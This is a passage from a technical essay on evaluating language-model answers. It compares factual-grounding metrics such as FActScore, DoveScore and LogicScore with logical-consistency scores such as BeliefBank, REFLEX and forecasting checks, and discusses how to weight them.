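Three hired annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models:

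| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the text drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim true, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling namesakes apart. Someone choosing between the two on G alone would pick Llama, even though it misleads more.

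An automatic version, which uses OpenAI models for the grouping and checking, ranked the three models in the same order on D-FActScore, but its scores were too high. It gave Llama 86.4, which reduced the gap between Llama's two scores from 16.4 points to 8.9. Newer systems may be better at telling apart entities with the same name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a database built from a language model's knowledge, a task that requires deciding whether entries with the same name refer to the same thing. Of the same-name entries the system merged, 98% belonged together, and all 100 of the same-name pairs it kept apart in a test sample were different. Building a database is a different task from reading a biography, though, and the models that wrote the biographies all date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

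D-FActScore still averages over claims. If nineteen claims describe the swimmer and the twentieth gives the other man's date of death, the biography scores 0.95 even though it gives the wrong date for the swimmer's death.

It also tests only identity. Chiang and Lee point out that a text could say Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but neither metric checks whether one explains the other.

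### Events in the wrong order

A text can also imply a cause without stating one. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike hits Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. If a text mentions the trip to the movies first, it looks like the reason for the violence, even though all three claims are still true.

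The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 items made from human-written summaries of books and TV episodes. For each item, GPT-4o-mini split the summary into events and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled events, adding one at a time, and was told that each new event happened after the existing text. Every story comes in four levels of difficulty, which depend on how many pairs of events are out of order. Stories with fewer such pairs are closer to the truth and harder to detect as false.

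Zheng and colleagues also had the model retell each true and each false version in another narrative style, such as one with flashbacks. The retellings keep the meaning, so a metric can't do well by penalizing every text that departs from chronological order. Annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that at least 96% at each level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events.

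The table gives each method's AUROC for telling true summaries from reordered ones, where guessing scores 50. All three methods use GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues designed the DoveScore metric for this problem.

| Level | Pairs out of order | FActScore | Judge reading the whole text | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 50.85 | 68.77 | 69.06 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 51.06 | 66.39 | 68.27 |
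| Hard | 30–40% | 50.24 | 63.17 | 65.80 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 49.65 | 58.57 | 57.87 |
| Average | | 50.45 | 64.23 | 65.25 |

FActScore is no better than guessing, and a stronger model would not help, because even a perfect checker would find every claim in both versions supported and give them the same score. The whole-text judge at least has access to the order of the claims, and its score of 64.23 was the best among the existing methods. That figure probably understates what such a judge could do now, since the other models tested were open and had at most 70 billion parameters.

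### DoveScore and its dilution problem

DoveScore first sorts an answer's claims into events and descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts," and checks both against the source. For the supported events, it then compares the order implied by the answer with the order in the source.

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E is the share of events with support, and S_D is the share of descriptions with support. The order score, S_EO, is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

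Suppose the reordered story about Amy also says that she is beautiful. It then contains three events and one description, all supported by the source. The story wrongly places the trip to the movies before both the violence and the breakup, so two of the three event pairs are out of order and S_EO is 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, while the FActScore is 1.

Rearranging the formula shows how much a wrong order can cost:

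DoveScore = G − (supported events ÷ all claims) × (1 − S_EO)

The penalty for misordering events can't exceed the share of claims that are events. Suppose a medical summary contains eighteen background facts and two events: the patient took a new drug, and then a rash appeared. If the summary reverses the two events, the drug no longer looks like a possible cause of the rash. S_EO is 0, but only a tenth of the claims are events, so the score is 0.1 × 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. More background facts would raise the score further.

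Dilution also occurs among the events themselves. Ten events form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events puts only one pair out of order. An answer made up entirely of those ten events would score 44/45, or 0.98, even if the swap reversed cause and effect. This probably explains why DoveScore did worst at the extreme level, where it fell slightly behind the same model reading the whole text.

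One remedy is to multiply. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for AI agents, gives the formula that a benchmark called BEAM uses for questions about the order of events:

score = share of reference events found × (τ + 1) ÷ 2

τ is a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. When there are no ties, (τ + 1) ÷ 2 equals S_EO. In the drug example, BEAM's formula gives 1 × 0 = 0. That suits a question that asks only about order. In a general metric it would be as fragile as the geometric mean. An answer with two events can have an order score of only 0 or 1, so the result would depend entirely on the sorting model, which Zheng and colleagues themselves single out as the part that most needs research. Reporting S_EO next to G avoids this.

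Another remedy is to state the order as a claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a way to extract claims that restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. Applied to the summary, it could yield "The rash appeared before the patient took the drug", which the record contradicts. The same step would expose the false "because" about Mount Fuji. This is easier to act on than a low order score because it identifies the error. However, if the relation becomes a 21st claim, G falls only to 20/21, or 0.95, unless contradicted claims carry an extra penalty. The extractor also has to recognise an order that the text may only imply.

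*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atoms. It adds that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the original text implied.

### Missing links

An answer can get the people and the order right and still omit a step its argument needs. *LOGICSCORE* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. One answer says, with citations, that Steve Stevens played the guitar and released the album *Atomic Playboys*. It then says that Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank and belongs to Warner Music Group. Although its citations are 90% precise, the answer never says that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros., so the reader has no reason to connect him with the company.

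LogicScore looks for such holes by searching backwards from the correct answer, which the evaluator must already know:

1. An LLM rewrites the long answer as a list of short propositions.
2. The search starts from a proposition that mentions the correct answer. For "Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group", the other name, Warner Bros. Records, becomes the bridge.
3. It looks for another proposition that mentions the bridge, takes the new name in that proposition as the next bridge, and repeats.
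4. It succeeds if it reaches something named in the question, here the *Top Gun* theme. If it runs out of propositions first, there is no path.

In this case, the search can get from Warner Music Group to Warner Bros. Records and Burbank, but nothing leads from there to Stevens.

LogicScore reports three measures. *Completeness* is 1 if a path exists and 0 otherwise. *Conciseness* is the number of propositions on the path divided by the number in the whole answer, or 0 if there is no path. *Determinateness* is 1 if an LLM that sees only the question and the long answer gives the same short answer as the original model, and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for the *Top Gun* answer because that LLM answered James Conkling, the founder of Warner Bros. Records.

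Yan and colleagues tested more than 20 models on three sets of questions that require several facts. Gemini-3-Pro's attribution precision, which measures how relevant its citations are, was 92.85%. Its averages on LogicScore's measures, in percent, were much less even:

| Dataset | Completeness | Conciseness | Determinateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 78.65 | 39.69 | 98.56 |
| MusiQue | 59.21 | 38.98 | 94.10 |
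| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.78 | 53.93 | 94.69 |

The paper's abstract contrasts the 92.85% with a Conciseness of 35.11%, but the second figure doesn't match the Conciseness score for any of the three datasets, which average 44.2%. The contrast still holds with the figures in the table.

The low score is harder to interpret because Conciseness reflects both whether an answer has a path and how much of the answer is on it. On MusiQue, about 41% of Gemini's answers had no path and scored zero. Dividing the Conciseness score of 38.98 by the 59.21% of answers with a path suggests that about 66% of the propositions in those answers were on it. The same calculation gives about 50% for HotpotQA and 63% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. So a good part of the low score comes from extra detail in answers that hold together. Extra detail wastes a reader's time, but it is a much smaller fault than a missing link and is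 sometimes useful background.

The prompt may have encouraged it, since it called for "as many short sentences as possible" while keeping the key information, and each additional sentence off the path lowers Conciseness. The choice of prompt does affect scores. The largest Qwen3 model scored 35.25% on MusiQue with this step-by-step prompt, up from 23.24% with an older prompt.

Extraction errors can lower the score too. If the LLM drops one proposition, or the search fails to match "DLR" in one sentence with "German Aerospace Center" in another, a sound answer falls to 0 on both Completeness and Conciseness. People who checked 100 examples judged 96.75% of the rewritten propositions correct on average, and 94.14% on MusiQue, where the questions are hardest. An answer with a wrong conclusion also gets 0 on both, even if its reasoning has no gaps, because the search starts from the correct answer.

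### A path is not a proof

The opposite error, a path where nothing follows, is also possible. Another of the questions asks where Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters, and the answer is Cologne:

| Model | What it wrote, in brief | FActScore | Verdict of Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | The German Aerospace Center employs Walter and has its headquarters in Cologne. | 0.88 | connected |
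| GPT-4o | Walter trained at the German Aerospace Center, or DLR. DLR has a control centre in Cologne. | 1.0 | broken |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Walter held a research post at Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois. | 1.0 | deviated |

FActScore puts the only answer that makes the case last, probably because Claude's answer also contained extra material.

GPT-4o's answer gives the right city, but its argument is bad. A person can train somewhere without working there, and an organisation can have a control centre far from its headquarters. But if the extractor writes "DLR has a control centre" and "The control centre is in Cologne" as separate propositions, shared names link every step from Cologne back to Walter, and a search that follows only names would find a path. LogicScore's Completeness therefore measures whether steps are connected, and a high score does not show that any step is valid.

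The test that Rubin-Toles and colleagues use for filtering answers is stricter, because it requires a reader to be able to deduce each claim. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same idea to scientific writing. In the ideal version, someone who knows all the relevant facts starts with the question and the accepted facts, then repeatedly adds the claims that follow directly from what has been accepted so far. Any claim never added is wrong or lacks a basis. Under this test, "Walter's employer has its headquarters in Cologne" can't be deduced from the control centre, but it could still be included if it is among the accepted facts. In practice, an LLM also has to judge what follows from what, which is harder than matching names.

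### True claims that don't apply

Sometimes a claim is true but about the wrong case, like the weekday visiting hours given to someone who asks about Sunday. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested how well six models resist such claims, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without help. After reading a true statement outside the question's scope, the models chose the wrong answer it hinted at 29.26% of the time on average. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, did so 72.79% of the time, and the other five did so between 16% and 26% of the time. False statements on the right subject misled the models 75.38% of the time, so grounding is still worth measuring. But an evaluator who uses an LLM judge should expect true, irrelevant material to mislead the judge sometimes.

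Omissions are harder still. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading messages from public debate, giving them the claim and its context but not the fuller evidence the annotators had. The models could often work out how readers would interpret a message and what its author intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it left something out or took something out of context.

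### Recognising the failure

The most obvious sign is a G close to 1 on an answer that someone who knows the source calls misleading. Evaluators can look for more specific signs without reading every answer:

- **Claims about one person have support from articles about different people.** The program only has to record which document supported each claim.
- **G stays the same when the sentences are shuffled.** This tests the metric more than the answer. If claims keep their names and dates and the score doesn't move, the metric is blind to order.
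- **The conclusion depends on a name that the preceding steps never introduced.** In the *Top Gun* answer, Warner Bros. Records appears from nowhere.
- **The answer makes far more claims than the question needs.** The additional claims may be harmless, but they dilute any error in the claims that matter.

Asking a second model to reach the conclusion from the written answer alone is less informative than it seems. Gemini-3-Pro passed this test on 94% of MusiQue questions, although only 59% of its answers contained a path to the correct answer. Some of the answers that passed without such a path were probably wrong but consistently argued. In others, the second model may have supplied missing steps itself.

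A consistency check that reads only the answer can catch some of these faults:

| Fault | What can catch it | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Merged identities | A rule that the merged life breaks, such as nobody working before they were born | Dates that happen to fit, since a man born in 1936 can die in 1970 |
| Reordered events | A rule about order, such as nobody testifying after their death | Any order that could have happened |
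| Missing link | A validity check that takes its factual premises only from the answer | A gap that the check fills with a premise from the documents, as VeriCoT can |
| Omitted or misplaced context | Usually nothing | An answer that is consistent as far as it goes |

Valid reasoning can even make the problem worse. If the biography then said, "So Hanley died in his thirties," the step would pass because it follows from the two dates, although on the evidence given it is true of neither man.

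Numerical relations are easier to check because a solver can recompute them from the source. *SoK* reports that VeriFin, a system that takes figures from company filings and uses a solver to test claims about them, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. The comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

The consistency score can't catch the lie in the story about Amy. Going to the movies, being hit and breaking up can happen in that order, so the claims don't contradict each other or break any rule. G and L are both 1, so the composite stays at 1 no matter how much weight consistency gets. Catching the lie requires a better grounding test, one that compares the order of events with the source.

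## What goes wrong when consistency dominates

When w is 0.1, nine tenths of the composite's weight goes to a consistency check that may use no evidence at all. The fictional report on ward A then scores 0.94 and the sound one 0.80. Besides inventing a story, an answer can get a high L without being right by dropping a true claim that conflicts with false ones, following a wrong rule, or asserting too little to break any rule.

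### Valid steps from a false premise

A model can reason validly from one false premise to many unsupported claims. If it writes that every surgical ward has a helipad, it can infer that ward A has one, and then that ward A needs a lift to the roof and staff trained to receive helicopters. Each valid step adds a satisfied rule to L and an unsupported claim to G. With one false premise and nine valid steps that depend on it, L is 9/9 and G can be as low as 0/10.

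L can also penalize a model for making a true claim that contradicts its earlier mistake. Suppose the model starts from the same false premise, notes that ward A is surgical, and then correctly says that ward A has no helipad. This answer contains one more true claim than an answer that concludes ward A has a helipad, but it gets a lower L because it contradicts itself.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that coherent explanations are poor evidence that a model understands what it is doing. In the experiments, an LLM (mainly Claude Opus 4.5) read performance measurements, named a likely cause of a problem, chose a change and saw the result. The two tasks were speeding up compiled programs and tuning a small neural network.

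| Task | Changes that improved performance | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model said its change would reduce cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speed-up had some other cause. In the neural network case, the model correctly blamed a change of training method for unstable results, but its remedy raised the error measure from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model could not see the processor's inner workings, so it fell back on rules of thumb that often worked. It could see the network's behaviour, but this was not enough for it to work out how to fix the problem.

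This evidence is limited. Chacón Sartori assumed that coherence was constant because the required output format enforced it, and did not measure it. The experiments therefore can't show that explanations become less grounded as they become more coherent. The paper also uses "grounding" to mean predicting a measurement, rather than having support from a source. It describes ten rounds of tuning on one network, so the 60% and 90% may represent only 6 and 9 successes. An appendix reports average success rates of at most 33% in a related compiler test, compared with 72% in the main result.

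Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can't show how common the problem is, but correctly argues that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that coherence always signals grounding. Someone choosing w, however, still needs to know how often coherent answers are wrong.

### BeliefBank

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system that trades confidence in single beliefs against violations of rules. They asked a question-answering model called Macaw yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A solver then decided which answers to flip between true and false, so as to minimise:

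cost = λ × total confidence of the flipped answers + total penalty of the broken rules

This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient solvers exist. The factor λ sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the rules, and the researchers tuned it on separate data. Two penalties also affect how strongly the system enforces consistency, one for "backward" rules, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog or a cat or ...", and one for all other rules. The researchers chose both penalties for accuracy, trying many values on 1,072 labelled facts and keeping those that gave the highest F1.

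The table gives the results after all the questions. Consistency is 1 minus the violation rate, as in L.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminding the model of earlier answers on the topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The solver raised both scores, while the reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points without making the answers more consistent.

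Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but also many absurd ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver did well because such errors tend to clash with several of the true statements the model accepted. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules, including one about trees, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

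Part of the gain may come from how Kassner and colleagues made the answer key. People labelled some starting facts about each animal or plant, and the rules generated the other labels. The solver therefore enforced the same rules that had produced part of the answer key, including any wrong rules.

The solver could also turn a correct belief into a false one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules treated such traits as weak signs of being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the correct belief and a strong rule supporting it, so the solver changed the belief to "a rat is a cat".

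### How a rule penalty flips a true claim

In the hospital example, suppose a model is 0.9 confident that ward A is a surgical ward, which is true. It is also 0.6 confident in each of three false claims: that the ward has delivery rooms, that it has midwives, and that it has newborn cots. For each of these features, there is a rule that a ward with that feature is not surgical. Each rule has a penalty r, and λ is 1.

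| Option | Confidence given up | Rules broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 3 | 3r |
| Reject the true claim | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reject all three false claims | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Rejecting only one or two of the false claims never gives the lowest total. If r is below 0.3, the solver changes nothing. If r is above 0.3, it rejects the claim that ward A is surgical, and raising r further never makes it reject the false claims instead. If there had been only one false claim and r were high enough, the solver would have rejected that claim, because doing so adds 0.6 to the total, while rejecting the ward A claim adds 0.9.

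The flip lowers G from 1/4 to 0/4 and raises L from 0/3 to 3/3. The composite rises from 0.125 to 0.50 with w = 0.5, and from 0.025 to 0.90 with w = 0.1, even though the only change was to make the one true claim false.

Doubling λ would raise the threshold for r to 0.6, but the solver would still reject the true claim, "surgical". If the hospital's records support that claim and the evaluator therefore raises its weight from 0.9 to 5, the solver instead rejects the three false claims once r exceeds 0.6.

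### REFLEX

BeliefBank depended on rules that people had checked. Its successor, REFLEX, gets its rules from the model. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had a model generate reasons for each option in a multiple-choice question, then reasons for those reasons. The model also rated its confidence in every statement and every inference. The solver minimises:

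cost = total confidence of the flipped statements + total weight of the broken rules

The weight of a generated rule is the model's confidence in it. Fixed weights discourage the solver from giving a statement and its negation the same truth value or accepting more than one option. The researchers tuned nine settings on practice questions from one dataset, EntailmentBank, and used the same values for all three tests.

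| Dataset | Consistency, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy hardly changed. The largest accuracy gain, on OBQA, was five questions out of 500. REFLEX was designed to make answers follow from stated beliefs without harming accuracy, and it did. But an evaluator would have been wrong to take the rise in L as a sign of more correct answers.

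Enforcing consistency can turn a correct judgement into a mistake when the premises are false. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to two false statements: that river deltas are water reservoirs, and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It correctly rejected the conclusion that deltas are reservoirs that can always provide fresh water, but the solver reversed that judgement to make it consistent with the other two. Logic alone could not determine which of the three judgements to change.

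Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. The system failed to correct a false belief in about 30% of them and lacked an important rule in about 30%. About 10% involved a bad rule, such as one that infers that spiders catch prey by trickery because some animals do. The categories could overlap.

REFLEX may have gained less accuracy than BeliefBank because the same model generated both its rules and its beliefs, so the rules could contain the model's misconceptions. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different questions and measures.

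### Rules with exceptions

A correct answer can break a rule that is too general. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, give "if it is a bird, it can fly" as an example of a general rule. The correct answer that a penguin cannot fly breaks this rule.

| Answer | G | L |
|---|---|---|
| A penguin is a bird. It cannot fly. | 2/2 | 0/1 |
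| A penguin is a bird. It can fly. | 1/2 | 1/1 |

The first answer scores w and the second scores 1 − 0.5w, so the second, which is false, wins whenever w is below 2/3. If the answer is longer, with ten claims, ten applicable rules and no other faults, the false version still wins whenever w is below 0.5.

Writing the exception into the rule solves this case, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Giving less reliable rules a smaller penalty also helps, but BeliefBank could not do this because it gave nearly all its rules the same penalty. REFLEX gives each generated rule its own weight, so the solver can violate a doubtful rule to keep a well-supported belief. L is the unweighted share of rules satisfied, so it counts "birds can fly" as much as "nothing is both alive and dead".

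### Asserting too little to be wrong

The method that Calanzone and colleagues propose trains a model to make rules hold. For the rule that flowers are mortal, applied to a daffodil, the probability that the rule holds is:

1 − P(a daffodil is a flower) × (1 − P(a daffodil is mortal))

Given the rule that daffodils are mortal if they are flowers, the model can raise its consistency score by learning that daffodils are mortal or by denying that they are flowers. The researchers prevent the denial by adding known facts to the rule, so that only truth assignments in which the daffodil is a flower count as correct.

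A model that calls almost everything false can still score fairly well when consistency dominates. One of their comparison models learned to do this through ordinary training on statements of which about 90% were false. Its F1 for recognising true statements fell from 0.81 to 0.03, but its consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. If F1 stands in for G, a composite with w = 0.1 gives this nearly useless model a score of 0.65.

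BeliefBank's backward rules address the same problem. If a model answers that a poodle has a tail, it can't also answer that a poodle is none of the things that have tails. But these rules also connect tails to cats, so they probably contributed to the mistake about rats.

### Evidence that consistency predicts accuracy

There are good reasons to give consistency a lot of weight. A contradiction always reveals an error, and if a model's mistakes are independent, they are unlikely to be consistent with each other. Forecasting is a useful test because an evaluator can check consistency immediately and accuracy after the events happen.

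In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, each in a separate query. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better.

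The table shows correlations for six of the ten checks, on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions made from news articles. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether a model could pass the check by answering 50% to every question, based on the check's definition.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions | Does 50% always pass? |
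|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| P(A and B) is within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| P(A or B) is within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three it fails have the highest correlations. This fits the idea that a check is most informative when noncommittal answers can't pass it, although the pattern is weaker on the platform questions.

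Paleka and colleagues tested only a small set of forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%. They also note that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. General ability may not explain the whole relationship, because error rates on a broad knowledge test had somewhat lower correlations with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38).

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a newer comparison, gives a stronger result. It ranked 15 models by inconsistency and by Brier score on one-day stock forecasts, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the models' inconsistency varied about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency was therefore a good guide to which models were more accurate, but it greatly exaggerated how much more accurate they were.

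When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove conflicts, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced inconsistency without targeting it. These results suggest that improving accuracy makes a model more consistent more reliably than improving consistency makes it more accurate.

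Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can spread an error instead of removing it. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election but gives the candidate's party only 40%. Moving both to 45% removes the conflict, but if 50% was right for both, the change makes the correct forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this as "stealing" strength from one forecast for another, and proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to resolve the conflict.

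These correlations compare whole models, but an evaluator often has to compare answers from one model. VeriCoT's passes gave mixed evidence on whether consistency helps with that. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, found a clearer difference using another kind of consistency. They sampled several reasoning traces for each question, collected the different final answers, and calculated how likely the model considered each answer at each step of a trace. A trace's consistency is the share of steps at which its own final answer was the most likely.

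On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this share averaged 0.82 for correct traces and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 0.89 and 0.27. The researchers then trained models with this measure as part of the reward, without using the correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.6% to 68.2%, slightly above the 67.4% it reached with GRPO, a method that uses correct answers.

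This is impressive evidence for that measure, but the measure differs from L because it applies no logical rules. A trace could contradict itself and still score well if it kept favouring the same final answer.

### When errors are shared

Zhang and colleagues focused on questions to which the model gave more than one final answer. If every sample ends in the same answer, every trace gets a consistency of 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. The researchers also show mathematically that rewarding the majority answer makes a model more certain of the answer it already favours, even if that answer is wrong.

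*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors repeated in every sample stayed as common or became more common. All four types of error detector it tested had trouble catching the repeated errors.

One possible cause is training data that repeats the same mistake many times. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, measured against every error the generator could have made. When the wrong solutions followed one systematic false rule, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on the model's size, so the models did not favor the correct solution.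 In a separate experiment, the correct rule did slightly better than a different false rule, so consistent errors do not always persist. The results support this mechanism but don't show how common it is in larger models, since the ones tested are tiny by current standards.

Consistency is therefore most informative when errors are scattered and the rules come from an independent, reliable source, and least informative when the same misconception affects the premises, the conclusion and the rules.

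### Recognising a misleading L

When a model revises its answers to satisfy the rules, the logical consistency score (L) may rise while the factual grounding score (G) stays the same. In that case, the revisions are probably not making the answers more accurate. If G falls, the model may be deleting or reversing true claims, and the evaluator should compare the two versions claim by claim.

In coherent fiction, many unsupported claims depend on one premise. The evaluator can replace that premise with one the evidence supports and ask the model to continue from there. If most of the other unsupported claims disappear, the original premise led to them, and the high L showed only that the model had reasoned correctly from it.

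When a rule is too general, by contrast, many answers break it with well-supported claims. Reading a few of these answers will usually reveal the exception that the rule missed.

The evaluator can easily test whether the check rewards evasion by scoring three dummy answers: one that denies everything, one that gives every event a 50% chance, and one that makes only a vague remark. If any of them gets a high L, the check needs rules that such an answer would break, or at least a minimum number of applicable rules.

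Shared errors are the hardest to notice, because L can be high and the model's samples can all agree. A second model may help, since *Too Consistent to Detect* found that these errors often differ between models. In its experiments, adding information from another model's internal activity substantially improved detection. But two models can learn the same misconception from similar training data, so important claims still need checking against evidence that neither model wrote.

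## Choosing and testing the weights

An evaluator who picks w because it sounds reasonable has no way to find out whether it is wrong. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. State how much harm each type of error does.
2. Collect answers and have people label support and logic separately.
3. Derive the weight from the harms, or fit it to human judgements.
4. Sweep w from 0 to 1 and record where the ranking changes.
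5. Plant known errors in good answers and check that the right score falls.
6. Publish G and L beside the composite.

The harms should come before any scores, because anyone who has seen the ranking can find values that put a favoured model first.

### From harm to a weight

In an answer with n claims and m applicable rules, one unsupported claim lowers a weighted average by w/n, and one broken rule lowers it by (1 − w)/m. If an unsupported claim does c times as much harm as a broken rule, the two deductions are in proportion when:

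w = cn ÷ (cn + m)

The reports on ward A had ten claims and five rules. If an unsupported claim and a broken rule do equal harm, w should be 10/15 = 0.67. If an unsupported claim does three times as much harm, w should be 30/35 = 0.86.

The value of c depends on how people use the answers. In a handover note, an invented allergy can change a patient's treatment, while a weak inference between two true facts may change nothing. In a dosing calculation, a step that does not follow can be as dangerous as a false fact. Because n and m vary between answers, a fixed w matches the harms only for answers of typical length and structure.

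### Labelling support and logic separately

REVEAL is the best example to follow for the labelling. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built this dataset to test automatic checkers of reasoning, and describe it in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They split the labelling into two tasks because checking a passage closely and judging an argument can interfere with each other.

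In the logic task, annotators read the whole chain of reasoning and mark whether each step is relevant and whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference or does both. They then judge whether each inference follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that every stated fact is true. In the attribution task, annotators compare each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and mark it as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported.

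In one of their examples, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The answer gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, so that step fails on attribution. The conclusion passes on logic because 39.53 is more than 39.24. An annotator who gave only one overall mark would record that the answer is bad, but not which score should be low.

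The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 chains, of which 200 are fully correct. At least one step lacks full support (a grounding fault) in 77.3% of the chains, and at least one inference is wrong (a logical fault) in 18.5%. These figures imply that about 617 chains have only grounding faults, 158 have both kinds, and 27 have only logical faults. Those 27 show most directly how much a logical fault matters by itself, so a weight fitted to this mix would have little direct evidence behind it. An evaluator should collect extra answers of whichever type is rare.

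Five people labelled each item. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Jacovi and colleagues then moved the most disputed 18% of chains into a separate set, so agreement on the rest should be higher.

Agreement this low limits the precision of any fitted weight. Suppose people rate overall quality about as reliably as they labelled REVEAL, G and L vary equally and independently, and the true weight is 0.5. The 95% margin of error on the fitted weight is then roughly:

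√((1 − R) ÷ (R × N))

N is the number of answers and R is the reliability of the ratings. With one rater per answer, R is about 0.47, and the margin is ±0.15 for 50 answers and ±0.07 for 200. Averaging five raters increases R to about 0.82, which cuts the margins to ±0.07 and ±0.03. These margins are best cases because the formula ignores errors in G and L and any misunderstanding the raters share. Reporting a fitted weight to more than one decimal place is usually unjustified.

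How an evaluator combines the ratings matters too. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, compared its scores with the average rating from four people. The correlation was 0.222 with that average rounded to a whole number and 0.104 without rounding.

REVEAL's labels also have limits. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps labeled unsupported and found that 21 were factually correct. Most of the 21 lacked support because the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant or the check required further knowledge. The chains average 3.4 steps and come from Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2, all several generations old. Current models write much longer traces and often correct themselves midway, so their mix of errors is probably different. Evaluators should apply REVEAL's protocol to new answers.

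### Fitting the weight

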